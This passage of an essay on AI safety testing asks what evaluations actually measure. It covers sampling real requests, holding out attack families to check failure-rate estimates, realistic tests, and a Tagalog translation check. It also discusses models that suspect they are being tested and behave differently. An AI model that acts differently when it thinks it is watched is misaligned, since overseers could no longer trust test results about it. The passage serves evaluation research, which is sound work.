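In *What Did We Actually Measure* (2026), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests keeping track of these assumptions with two questions from the journal clubs where young scientists learn to criticise papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? If a model spots errors that testers inserted into published laboratory instructions, that is direct evidence that it can spot inserted errors, but not that it can help someone work out why their own experiment failed. The two abilities may well overlap, but someone has to show that they do.

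For ordinary use, a developer can support the link with data it already has. It can sort a random sample of real requests by language, subject and type of task, then compare each category's share of the sample with its share of the test. This gives rough values for k and u in the formula above. The categories have to be narrow enough, since one as broad as "questions about files" would hide the spreadsheet fault completely.

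Attackers choose their prompts after the developer has finished testing, so past traffic is a poor guide to what they will send. A developer can check whether its tests have predicted new attacks. It could set aside whole families of attack, estimate the failure rate from the rest, and compare that estimate with the actual rate for the families it set aside. If the estimates are regularly too low by a factor of ten, readers can raise the next one to match. Small errors over several years would be decent evidence that the tests represent future attacks, although the next attack could still be unlike all the others.

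If a model suspects tests, the developer would need to compare how often it is suspicious in tests and in real work, and measure how its behaviour changes when testers make it more or less suspicious. Critics of the Opus 4 assessment also wanted far more realistic tests, with believable users, cluttered file systems and useful work to do, and a check at the start that the model believed the situation was real. More realistic tests lower w, so the measured rate depends more on b, the rate the developer wants to know.

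Some links between test cases and the cases that matter are easy to check. Gaikwad's English test measured one small model's answers to 75 requests and supports a claim about similar requests in English. Checking whether the claim extends to Tagalog would have taken only a translation program and part of an afternoon, and would have shown that it does not.
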